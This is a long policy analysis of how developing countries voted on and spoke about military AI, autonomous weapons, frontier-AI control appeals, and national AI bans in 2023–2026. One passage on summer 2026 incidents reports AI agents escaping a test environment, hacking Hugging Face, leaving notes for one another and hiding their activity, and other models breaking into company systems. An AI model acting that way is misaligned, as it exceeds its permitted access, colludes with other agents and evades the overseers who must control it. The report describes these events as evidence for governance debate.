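The surprising votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, which have no nuclear weapons. None of them appears on Reaching Critical Will's list of delegations that explained their votes on the text in committee, so any account of their motives is a guess. Argentina's vote fits its alignment with Washington that day. The Central African Republic has relied on Russian military instructors and mercenaries since 2018, and Russia opposed the text. But the Central African Republic was among the countries that newly voted yes on autonomous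 weapons in 2024, so it does not consistently oppose rules on military AI.

Burundi is harder to explain. It voted against every AI text before the Assembly that day, including a third resolution, on AI in the military domain, which passed by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The other four opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea. The resolution, which the Netherlands and South Korea presented in committee, did little more than arrange informal discussions in Geneva. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls this resolution and the nuclear text pioneering efforts to understand the possible consequences of military AI. Burundi's opposition to informal discussions suggests that its government had a reason other than the content of a rule, perhaps a wish to please a partner.

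### How the Group of 77 voted

Of the Assembly's 193 members, 133 are on the Group of 77's list, including China. The other 60 include Mexico. For each vote, the countries named as voting no or abstaining give exact figures for the group. The rest either voted yes or were absent. The total number of absentees is 193 minus all the votes cast, but the summaries of the votes do not say how many of them belong to the group. This gives a range:

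Highest possible yes = 133 − group members voting no − group members abstaining

Lowest possible yes = highest possible yes − all absentees

Between 110 and 126 members of the group voted yes in the 2025 vote on autonomous weapons. Two members voted no and five abstained, so the other 126 either voted yes or were absent. Among all states, 164 voted yes, six voted no and seven abstained, which means 16 were absent. The lower figure assumes that all 16 belonged to the group, and the higher figure assumes that none did.

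| Vote in the full Assembly | Yes | No | Abstained | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 96–122 (72–92%) | 2 (2%) | 9 (7%) | 0–26 (0–20%) |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 108–132 (81–99%) | 1 (1%) | 0–15 (0–11%) | 0–9 (0–7%) |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 110–126 (83–95%) | 2 (2%) | 5 (4%) | 0–16 (0–12%) |
| AI in the military domain, 2025 | 111–127 (83–95%) | 2 (2%) | 4 (3%) | 0–16 (0–12%) |
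| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 63–117 (47–88%) | 4 (3%) | 0–44 (0–33%) | 0–22 (0–17%) |

The rows for 2024 and for nuclear command have wider ranges because they use only the number of abstentions, not the names of the states that abstained. The upper limit for nuclear command is 117 because one of the 118 yes votes came from Mexico, which proposed the text and is outside the group. In the 2026 committee vote, at least 103 members of the group (77 percent) voted yes, even if all 60 states outside it did too.

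The true shares for autonomous weapons are probably nearer the bottom of each range, because small missions in New York miss more meetings than large ones and the states that lose their vote over unpaid dues are mostly developing countries. Even so, at least seven in ten members of the group voted yes in the full Assembly every year.

The figure for the nuclear vote depends on how many of the 44 abstainers were developing countries. Many were probably American allies that rely on the US nuclear deterrent and did not want to vote against it. If none were developing countries, at least 107 members of the group voted yes, or 80 percent. Each abstainer from the group lowers that minimum by one, so ten would leave at least 97, or 73 percent. The lowest figure in the table, 63, assumes that every absentee and every abstainer was a developing country. In that case, Japan and all the NATO members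 that did not vote no would have voted yes.

### India's position

India's position matters more than its single vote because it is the largest country in the group and has nuclear weapons, a growing arms industry and armed borders with China and Pakistan. It voted against the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, both in the committee and in the full Assembly, but did not vote against the 2024 resolution. In 2025 it was not listed as opposing or abstaining, so it either voted yes or did not vote. It is much more likely to have voted yes, since its delegation had explained its vote to the committee.

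Indian diplomats' main stated objection is to where the talks take place. They argue that the CCW in Geneva is the right forum because it brings together the military powers and weighs humanitarian concerns against military needs, and that a second set of talks in the Assembly would duplicate its work. They have also called a binding treaty premature and warned against stigmatising a technology. Russia objected to the 2023 text on similar grounds. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), its delegate said the draft was meant to undermine what governments had built under the CCW.

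The change in India's vote may owe as much to the drafting as to any change in its views. In 2023 the Assembly was opening its own discussion of autonomous weapons, while in 2025 it asked governments to finish the work in Geneva. CCW decisions require consensus, so India can block any rule there that it dislikes. India gave up nothing by voting for the 2025 text, which also adopted its preferred forum.

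India seems to have stayed reluctant about binding rules after its opposition at the Assembly ended. In December 2024 Human Rights Watch still counted India among the countries that had helped to block treaty negotiations. Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026), an Austrian newspaper article from just before the November 2026 conference, names India with the United States, Russia and Israel as blocking binding rules. Several reports on the conference's outcome name only the other three. India may have softened its position or left the blocking to others.

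Pakistan took the opposite course from India and in 2013 became the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. It has nuclear weapons and faces India's larger army across its border, so its national interest could favour either supporting or opposing a ban. But Pakistan cannot match India's spending on weapons, and a ban would protect it from an arms race that it would probably lose. India is competing with China and has more reason to keep its options open. It rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar reason.

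### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for its Seventh Review Conference, where autonomous weapons were the most contested subject. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of the year. The ICRC wanted binding rules drafted within one year. These would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restrict the rest.

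An expert group chaired by the Netherlands had done the preparatory work. In early September the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners were already accusing leading countries of stalling.

Before the conference, seven countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists them as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Of these, only Brazil and Panama are on the Group of 77's list. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but under the consensus rule one objection can stop a decision, and the proposal failed.

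The United States, Russia and Israel led the resistance. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) says that they mainly objected to a binding outcome. Accounts differ on which country mattered most. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Russia weakened the agreement, and Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) says that campaigners blamed Russia above all.

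Early on Saturday 21 November, delegates settled for a two-year mandate. A group of government experts will draw up an agreement and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something voluntary. ABC Color says the 128 countries agreed to open formal negotiations, while Khaama Press says they failed to agree to do so. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used the word "elaborate", which fits either account. She called the outcome a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

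The two-year delay is hurting people in developing countries now. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) cites a UN report that more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026 came from drone strikes, some of them by semi-autonomous drones. But the kind of rule governments are discussing might not have prevented most of those casualties. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a drone that a person flies into a market, although attacking civilians with it is already a war crime.

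The conference is weaker evidence of individual countries' positions than the Assembly votes. Delegates took no vote on the seven-country proposal, so there is no list of who would have voted against it. A government that disliked binding rules could also stay silent and let Russia object. About a third of the UN's members, most of them developing countries, don't belong to the CCW and had no part in the decision.

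### How much a yes vote is worth

Almost every country that voted for resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, had nothing to give up by doing so. Most of them also gave up little by voting for rules on autonomous weapons, since few developing countries make advanced ones. That is changing, though. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told the American broadcaster NPR that some autonomous weapons are now easy to buy or even to build. If she is right, armies in poorer countries will soon be able to use weapons that their governments voted to regulate. Votes taken after that will be better evidence of whether those governments support limits on their own armies.

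Another nuclear vote shows roughly how far votes for a treaty can exceed the number of states that join it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 2017, bans the weapons outright for its members. In December 2025, 119 states voted for a resolution urging every country to join it. Only 74 had become parties by that October, so at least 45 of the states that voted yes had not joined the treaty themselves. Slow parliaments may be holding up some of them, and 95 states had at least signed. If votes on autonomous weapons turned into treaty memberships at the same rate, the treaty would start with about 100 members, probably not including the main producers.

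Votes against a text and abstentions are more informative than most yes votes, because they can annoy other governments, and a delegation that only wants to avoid trouble can vote yes or miss the vote. India's vote against in 2023 is strong evidence that it wanted to keep its options open. Yes votes are also informative when they come from governments that would have to change their own plans. Brazil's decision to help lead the proposal in Geneva is informative too, because it put Brazil in open disagreement with the United States and Russia.

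The votes often reflect the judgement of a few diplomats in New York following general instructions. They are not evidence of public opinion, which surveys on autonomous weapons measure separately.

### The missing vote on limiting AI capability

To compare support for the two kinds of prohibition fairly, we would need the same governments to vote on limiting AI capability. The resolutions above instead concern how armed forces use AI. The closest thing to a vote on civilian AI came on 25 November 2026, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

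The Russian resolution would not limit what anyone may build. It excludes military uses. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), its sponsors called for wider access to AI for developing countries and warned against a few companies and states monopolising it. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the countries that voted for it. The United States and the European Union objected.

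EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports a vote of 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, citing the UN, though the Russian outlets report 42 abstentions. Russia and Belarus voted yes but are not in the Group of 77, so at most 77 of its members, or 58 percent, could have done so. At least 56 members did not support a text that promised them the access to AI that their governments keep asking for. Many of them may have agreed with the aim but disliked the sponsor, Russia, because of its war in Ukraine. The result of a vote on a training cap would also depend partly on which government proposed it.

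The vote on resolution 80/23, about AI in nuclear command, is the closest available comparison for a vote to cap AI capability, because both rules would mainly restrain a few powerful states. But a cap could also make people in developing countries lose access to future models, whereas they give up no useful service when a nuclear power keeps people in charge of its missiles. Some governments that voted for the resolution could therefore well oppose a cap.

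## What developing countries' governments have said and signed about frontier AI

The UN has never voted on a limit to AI capability. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) comes closer than any other text to testing what governments think of capability-based rules, because it concerns the most capable models themselves, however they are used. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September 2026. The call bans nothing, and leaders could choose whether to sign it. By late November 32 states had signed, and at most 17 of them were developing countries.

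### What the Call for Control asks for

The leaders ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

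A threshold of this kind would serve as a warning. Suppose the new institution had set one at a model's ability to copy itself to another computer without help, and a developer's tests showed that its latest model could do this. Somebody would report the result and governments would meet, but the developer would have broken no rule and could carry on unless its own government stopped it. Under the Global Call's red line on self-replication, the developer would already be in breach.

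The Call creates no agency, specifies no thresholds and sets up no compulsory testing (Hindustan Times, 2026). The leaders also do not ask anyone to slow down (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). They do ask for agreed measurements, verification and a forum where states can react, all of which a cap on capability would need. Signing is therefore weak evidence that a government would accept a cap, but better evidence that it thinks international rules should cover what models can do as well as what people do with them.

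The leaders also promise stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Like the article on peaceful nuclear energy in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the promise specifies no amounts and puts nobody in charge of keeping it. The request about evaluation is more specific, but it would help a country check foreign models, not obtain them.

### Who signed

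The list of signatories that Finland's president published at the launch has 22 names. They represent 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Five of these countries belong to the Group of 77: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan and Türkiye also signed but are not members, and counting them as developing countries would bring the total to seven.

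The group's five signatories made up a quarter of the signing countries, although the group has about two-thirds of the seats at the UN. Three of the five are rich. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists India among the notable absentees, along with the United States, China, Britain, France and Japan. Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan also did not sign at the launch.

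The Call stayed open, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in November that 32 states and the European Commission had signed, 12 more states than in September, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Depending on how many of those 12 belong to the Group of 77, between five and 17 of the group's 134 members had signed, or at most about one in eight. Not signing is weaker evidence of opposition than voting no, because a government may not have been asked in time or may avoid appeals drafted by a few European leaders.

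According to the argument from national interest, countries that plan to train large models will resist limits. India has such plans and did not sign the Call, but the Emirates' signature doesn't fit the argument, because they have such plans too. They most likely signed because the Call would restrict a future developer very little. An Emirati company could train a model of any size, and the model would have to be tested before release, which the company's customers may want anyway.

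The Emirates and Singapore have also joined an American scheme, as has India. On 15 November 2026 the three signed a declaration on secure supply chains for AI with Qatar, the United States and five other countries, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). It covers transport, energy and digital platforms, with working groups on AI adoption and security. Countries with money, engineers or ports to offer can thus seek access to advanced AI directly from Washington, while those with less to offer depend more on what the UN can arrange.

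### The Paris and Bridgetown appeals

Two further appeals followed in November. French President Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty leaders, company executives and researchers, and the meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The leaders of Bahrain and Sierra Leone took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's list of the first six states to sign includes only one developing country, Bahrain. Two weeks later, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

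The Paris signatories want AI to be "widely available to all", according to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Developers promised to set up ways of interrupting their systems. This resembles the Global Call's termination principle, but the Paris text does not prohibit models that cannot be interrupted.

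The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, on 23 November, is better evidence about developing countries because one of them, Barbados, hosted it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley closed the summit by calling for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted member states to develop the framework within a year. Gill had explained beforehand that it would help countries build their own safety institutions and would not be a treaty or a regulation. The summit did not cover military AI. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the closing declaration as a political appeal without firm financial commitments, and found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had agreed to support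 it.

Mottley went further than the declaration. She said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government needed an off-switch, which must be a condition of purchase. A small country could write that condition into a contract without waiting for a treaty, but a supplier can easily do without a market of fewer than 300,000 people. Macron told the summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they get access to markets, which would give Barbados more leverage if large economies adopted the same condition.

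Most of the other requests at Bridgetown were for access. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up regional pools of shared AI chips. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the declaration names no donors. At the price in MIRI's paper, a third of that money would buy about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports Gill's estimate that researchers and developers in all 54 African countries have fewer than 1,000 such processors between them.

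Some of what developing countries want is useful for both access and safety. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, and the panel has stressed the value of testing in local languages. If a model passes a safety test in English, a Kenyan hospital may still know little about how it will answer a patient in Swahili. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that the UN's capacity-building network already has 27 centres in five regions. Some of them could test models in local languages if they had the chips and the staff.

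### What governments asked for in New York

At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the general debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The count includes hostile mentions, such as President Trump's.

France convened a separate Security Council meeting on 23 September. According to the Center, part of New York University, it was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The briefers included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

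Journalists covering the two meetings quoted ten Group of 77 governments at enough length to classify what they wanted. Some appear more than once in the table.

| Request | Governments |
|---|---|
| Access to AI, including money, skills and the freedom to build it | Bangladesh, Belize, Democratic Republic of the Congo, India, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa |
| A voice in the rules | Barbados, Belize, Brazil, Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Africa |
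| A ban on a use | None |
| A limit on capability | None; Pakistan was open to slower development, on a condition |

Bangladesh made the plainest request for access. Its prime minister, Tarique Rahman, did not want the digital divide to become "tomorrow's artificial intelligence divide" and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable technology. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, wanted Africa to have a say in the rules, and linked this to the continent's minerals and to processing more of them in Africa. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, a survey by Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), includes both speeches.

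The Democratic Republic of the Congo made both requests. Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka backed the proposed capacity-building fund and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, which her country exports. At the Security Council, her foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or just receive standards written by others. John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, thought that well-governed AI could improve public services. He warned that badly governed AI could leave poorer countries "dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

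President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil was harsher about the companies. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he accused a handful of them of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN, and called it an "unforgivable historical omission" to leave big tech and AI unregulated. He demanded regulation but did not name a use to forbid or a capability to limit, so a law on market power, taxes or data would also meet his demand.

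Pakistan came closest to addressing a cap on AI capability. Mohammad Ishaq Dar, its foreign minister, told the Council that his government took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" by a few countries or companies. Pakistan objects to who would control the limit, so it might drop the objection if the limit came with access and a vote. Negotiators could work with this version of the complaint that rich countries are blocking the path to development they took themselves.

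Nigeria and Argentina sounded much less willing to accept limits. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, reading President Bola Tinubu's speech, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war but spoke mostly about health, schools and farming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed government control of innovation in general and promised AI companies limited liability and tax incentives. In the passage that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, asserted each nation's right to develop its own models according to its own goals and did not mention limits. A training cap with an American and Chinese veto would clearly infringe that right.

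The clearest calls for prohibitions came from people who were not speaking for any government. The prohibitions Guterres called for all concerned uses of AI. ITWeb reports that he said machines must never take life-and-death decisions and children must never be test subjects for unregulated systems, and that he rejected killer robots. In the same speech he asked for "responsible pacing" of AI development but did not say how to achieve it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI came closest to a capability-based rule when he said that companies should not build systems unless they have strong evidence that they can keep them aligned, monitored and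 safe. A law to that effect would prohibit a class of systems, but he did not ask for one.

The United States and China, the two states that a cap would restrain most, gave the idea little encouragement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted bodies like the Council to share good practice and not to set up "a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, favoured closer cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. A developing country that asked for a cap in September would have done so after at least one of these governments had refused one.

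### How much the speeches show

Heads of government have only a few minutes to speak, so the subjects they choose are some evidence of their priorities. Their speeches suggest that developing countries care most about access to AI and having a say in decisions about it. This fits the argument from national interest, as does India's emphasis on its own models. Nigeria fits less well because it has no frontier developer to protect. Its president's impatience with warnings probably has more to do with hopes for growth, or distrust of the people giving the warnings, than with what the country would lose from a cap.

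Leaders' speeches are poor evidence of whether developing countries support bans. Reporters quoted no developing country asking for a ban on an AI use, yet most of them had voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons nine months earlier. Their diplomats support such rules when presented with a text, even though their leaders talk about other things. The same could be true of limits on capability, but nobody has presented them with a text on those. Leaders' requests for chips or calls for strong oversight don't show whether they would accept a cap.

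What leaders say also depends on their audience, which includes voters at home, lenders and governments that might supply them with technology, and they lose nothing by asking for money. The ten governments are also a small sample, and journalists chose them partly because they said something quotable. Pakistan's remark is probably the most useful because it includes a condition, which suggests what might change the government's mind.

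### Whether the other texts forbid anything

Developing countries have also joined in several broader texts on AI since 2024. The table includes the three appeals of late 2026 for comparison.

| Text or event | Support from developing countries | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| US-led Assembly resolution, March 2024 | Adopted without a vote, over 120 co-sponsors in all | Urges states not to deploy AI incompatible with human rights law |
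| Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | Adopted without a vote, over 140 co-sponsors in all | None |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | India hosted | None |
| Global Dialogue in Geneva, July 2026 | Open to all; El Salvador co-chaired | None; no negotiated agreement |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Most of its 29 founding signatories | None reported |
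| Call for Control, September 2026 | Between 5 and 17 members of the Group of 77 | None; thresholds trigger a meeting |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Bahrain among the first six states | None; developers promise a way to interrupt their systems |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | Barbados hosted | None |

Only the American resolution of March 2024 calls on member states to refrain from deploying certain AI systems, namely those that are incompatible with international human rights law or pose undue risks to human rights. This rule applies to deployment and is broad enough to cover mass surveillance. It is not binding, and each government judges its own systems, which is probably why every government could accept it. The Chinese resolution that followed in July is about helping developing countries that are struggling to keep pace. Mills reports that it drew more co-sponsors than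 the American one, although China's diplomacy, as well as the subject, may have contributed to the difference.

The day before the New Delhi summit's declaration came out, India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that there was already "huge consensus" and that he hoped for more than 80 endorsements, according to Common Dreams (2026). Organisers who want that many signatures are unlikely to include a prohibition, because any prohibition gives some government a reason not to sign.

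Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) renewed campaigners' call for governments to commit to red lines and asked the co-chairs to record them in the official outcome. The group, which works on human rights and technology, wanted bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulative systems. These bans are all use-based or close to it, and several would restrict what police forces in developing countries already do. Governments could easily avoid the request because the Dialogue ended in a summary by the co-chairs, not an agreement that states had to accept or reject.

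Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the meeting had never taken part in an AI debate before. An earlier report by his advisory body found that 118 countries, overwhelmingly in the Global South, were not part of the main international initiatives on AI. Many governments may therefore be silent on capability limits because they have no position yet, rather than because they oppose them.

The Group of 77 makes joint statements at such meetings, as it did through Uruguay in Geneva, but these have to suit both Argentina, which opposes regulating in advance, and South Africa, which signed the Call for Control. The group can easily ask for technology and training, because every member wants them. In the Havana Declaration, issued at a summit on science and technology in September 2023, its leaders asked for technology transfer and condemned technological monopolies, but did not prohibit any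 AI use or capability. The lack of a limit on capability in such a text shows only that the members had no common position in favour of one.

China offers developing countries a separate institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it founded in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, mostly low- and middle-income ones. Mills describes it as concentrating on technology transfer and development, in contrast to Western frameworks that put safety and rights first. It appeals to developing countries because it promises what the speakers in New York asked for, but that promise does not show whether its members would resist limits. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. These are objections to uses of AI, and they suit governments worried about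 foreign influence more than they suit those governments' critics at home.

### Whether the incidents of summer 2026 changed positions

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access. Meta also reported a breach. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* describes the agents in the Hugging Face attack leaving notes for one another and trying to hide their activity.

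These cases suggest that bans on uses are not enough. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so there was no user to punish, and the system had not been released to customers. Mandatory testing before release would not have prevented the attack either, because it happened during a test. To prevent it, a rule would have had to govern how developers contain and test capable systems, or whether they may build them.

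The incidents clearly influenced the Call for Control, whose text refers to AI systems "exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They were also part of the background to the Security Council meeting. It is harder to show that they changed any developing country's position.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed that a frontier model able to help non-state actors towards chemical or biological weapons could pose severe risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists them, and ten are members of the Group of 77: Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Of these ten, only Kenya, Singapore and the Emirates signed the Call at its launch. According to Computer Weekly, Brazil, Chile, India and Indonesia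 had accepted an earlier statement on frontier risks, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. None of the four signed the Call at its launch.

At its launch, the Call had fewer developing-country backers than the Seoul statement, which was signed before any of the incidents. The comparison is not quite fair, because ministers negotiated the Seoul statement at a summit, while the Call came from two Nordic leaders and goes further by proposing an institution. Some of the seven missing countries may also be among the twelve later signatories. Still, if the summer's events had won over the developing world, the list would probably have been longer.

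Bahrain and South Africa are the most likely to have changed position, since they signed the Call and had not signed in Seoul. Even so, the cause is uncertain, because they may not have been at the Seoul meeting. The incidents also came just before a burst of public warnings from inside the AI companies, including Amodei's call for a slower pace, so a government that signed on 21 September could have been reacting to either. Nigeria seems to have moved the other way. It signed the Seoul statement on severe risks in 2024, but its president dismissed paranoia in a 2026 speech. A government can hold both views, but the emphasis in the speech was no longer on caution.

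The comparison with five delegations goes back to 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so much of the rise in mentions of AI probably came before the summer. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports another count, given by Gill in November, in which 135 leaders raised AI in the Assembly's opening week, up from three in 2017. Neither figure separates the effect of the incidents from several years of growing interest.

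The Hugging Face attack could also lead governments to want more access to AI. Clément Delangue, the company's co-founder, told the Security Council that his team had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because it was less restricted than comparable American ones. A country with few security engineers might conclude that it needs capable models of its own for the next attack. According to a World Bank report that Gill cited, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A government that depends on one of those six could see both limits on what foreign companies may build and a supply of defensive tools as protection, and would have good reason to ask for them together.

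## What developing countries have banned in law and what they deploy

A UN speech or a vote on a UN resolution commits a government to little, but its own officials have to obey a domestic law. National rules are therefore stronger evidence of which bans developing countries accept. If governments follow their own interests, they will probably readily ban what fraudsters and companies do with AI, and restrict their police and armies much less.

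### What UNESCO's members agreed to

In November 2021 the General Conference of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. UNESCO then had 193 member states, including every member of the Group of 77. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* quotes the recommendation's clearest restriction, that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or character and letting the score affect how the authorities treat them. According to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, UNESCO spokeswoman Gabriela Ramos called such technologies invasive and incompatible with human rights but named no country that used them.

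The restriction has little legal weight. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) asks member states to apply the text "on a voluntary basis", whereas a UNESCO convention binds the states that ratify it. Members must put the recommendation before their national authorities and report on what they have done, but no court or inspector can punish a government that ignores it. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) overstates the text's force by claiming that it "explicitly prohibited" mass surveillance and social scoring, since "should not" in a voluntary text is advice.

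A government can also run a large camera network and claim to comply with the Recommendation, which accepts limits on human rights that have a lawful basis and are reasonable, necessary and proportionate. An interior ministry will usually say that its cameras meet that test. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted within days of the adoption that UNESCO's members included countries known to use AI for mass surveillance.

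Every developing country was a member, so the Recommendation cannot show which of them sincerely support it. The laws they later passed are more informative.

### Five countries' rules

Most lists of forbidden AI uses borrow from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which puts duties on risky systems and bans a few uses outright, including social scoring, manipulating people, predicting crime from a person's profile alone and collecting face images in bulk from the internet. Viet Nam, Brazil and Peru have written their own lists. India and Kenya rely on narrower rules about synthetic media and personal data.

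| Country | Status | Main bans | Exemption for security | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Nam | Law in force since March 2026 | Harmful deception with fake people or events; exploiting vulnerable groups; dangerous fake content | AI used solely for defence, security or ciphers | Fines left to decrees; prosecution possible |
| Brazil | Bill; passed the Senate in December 2024 | Manipulation; social scoring by public bodies; autonomous weapons; live face recognition in public | Defence is outside the bill; police have four exceptions | Up to R$50 million, or 2% of revenue |
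| Peru | Law of 2023; detailed rules in force since January 2026 | Deceptive manipulation; autonomous lethal systems in civilian life; mass surveillance without a legal basis | A legal basis removes much of the surveillance ban | Left mostly to existing authorities |
| India | Rules on synthetic media since February 2026 | Unlawful or unlabelled deepfakes | Government may exempt its agencies from the data protection law | Platforms lose protection from liability for users' posts |
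| Kenya | Data Protection Act of 2019 | Significant decisions made by software alone, with exceptions | National security and public interest | Up to 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower |

Viet Nam is the clearest test, because its legislators wrote a list of prohibitions four years after their government joined in the UNESCO text. IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* describes the law as a clear case of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of European rules to spread abroad. In VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an official translation, Article 7 bans systematic deception that causes serious harm and the exploitation of children, old people and other vulnerable groups. Both bans are close to European ones. The article does not ban social scoring, mass surveillance, live face recognition or crime prediction. Most of the European bans that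 Viet Nam left out would restrict the state.

The law also excludes AI "dedicated solely to national defense, security, and cipher purposes". A camera network that the police share with a traffic department would presumably still be covered, since it has another purpose. The agency running it might have to publish an impact assessment, leaving out any state secrets, but it could still use the network to identify people. Systems already running in March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance.

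Viet Nam's fines may turn out to be small. The law leaves the government to set them. index.vn's *Draft regulation proposes maximum administrative fines of up to 200 million VND* describes a draft decree for the wider digital technology industry that would cap fines for an organisation at 200 million VND (under $8,000). It is unclear whether that decree would cover breaches of the AI law. By contrast, Brazil's bill allows fines of about $8 million, according to FairNow's *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?*.

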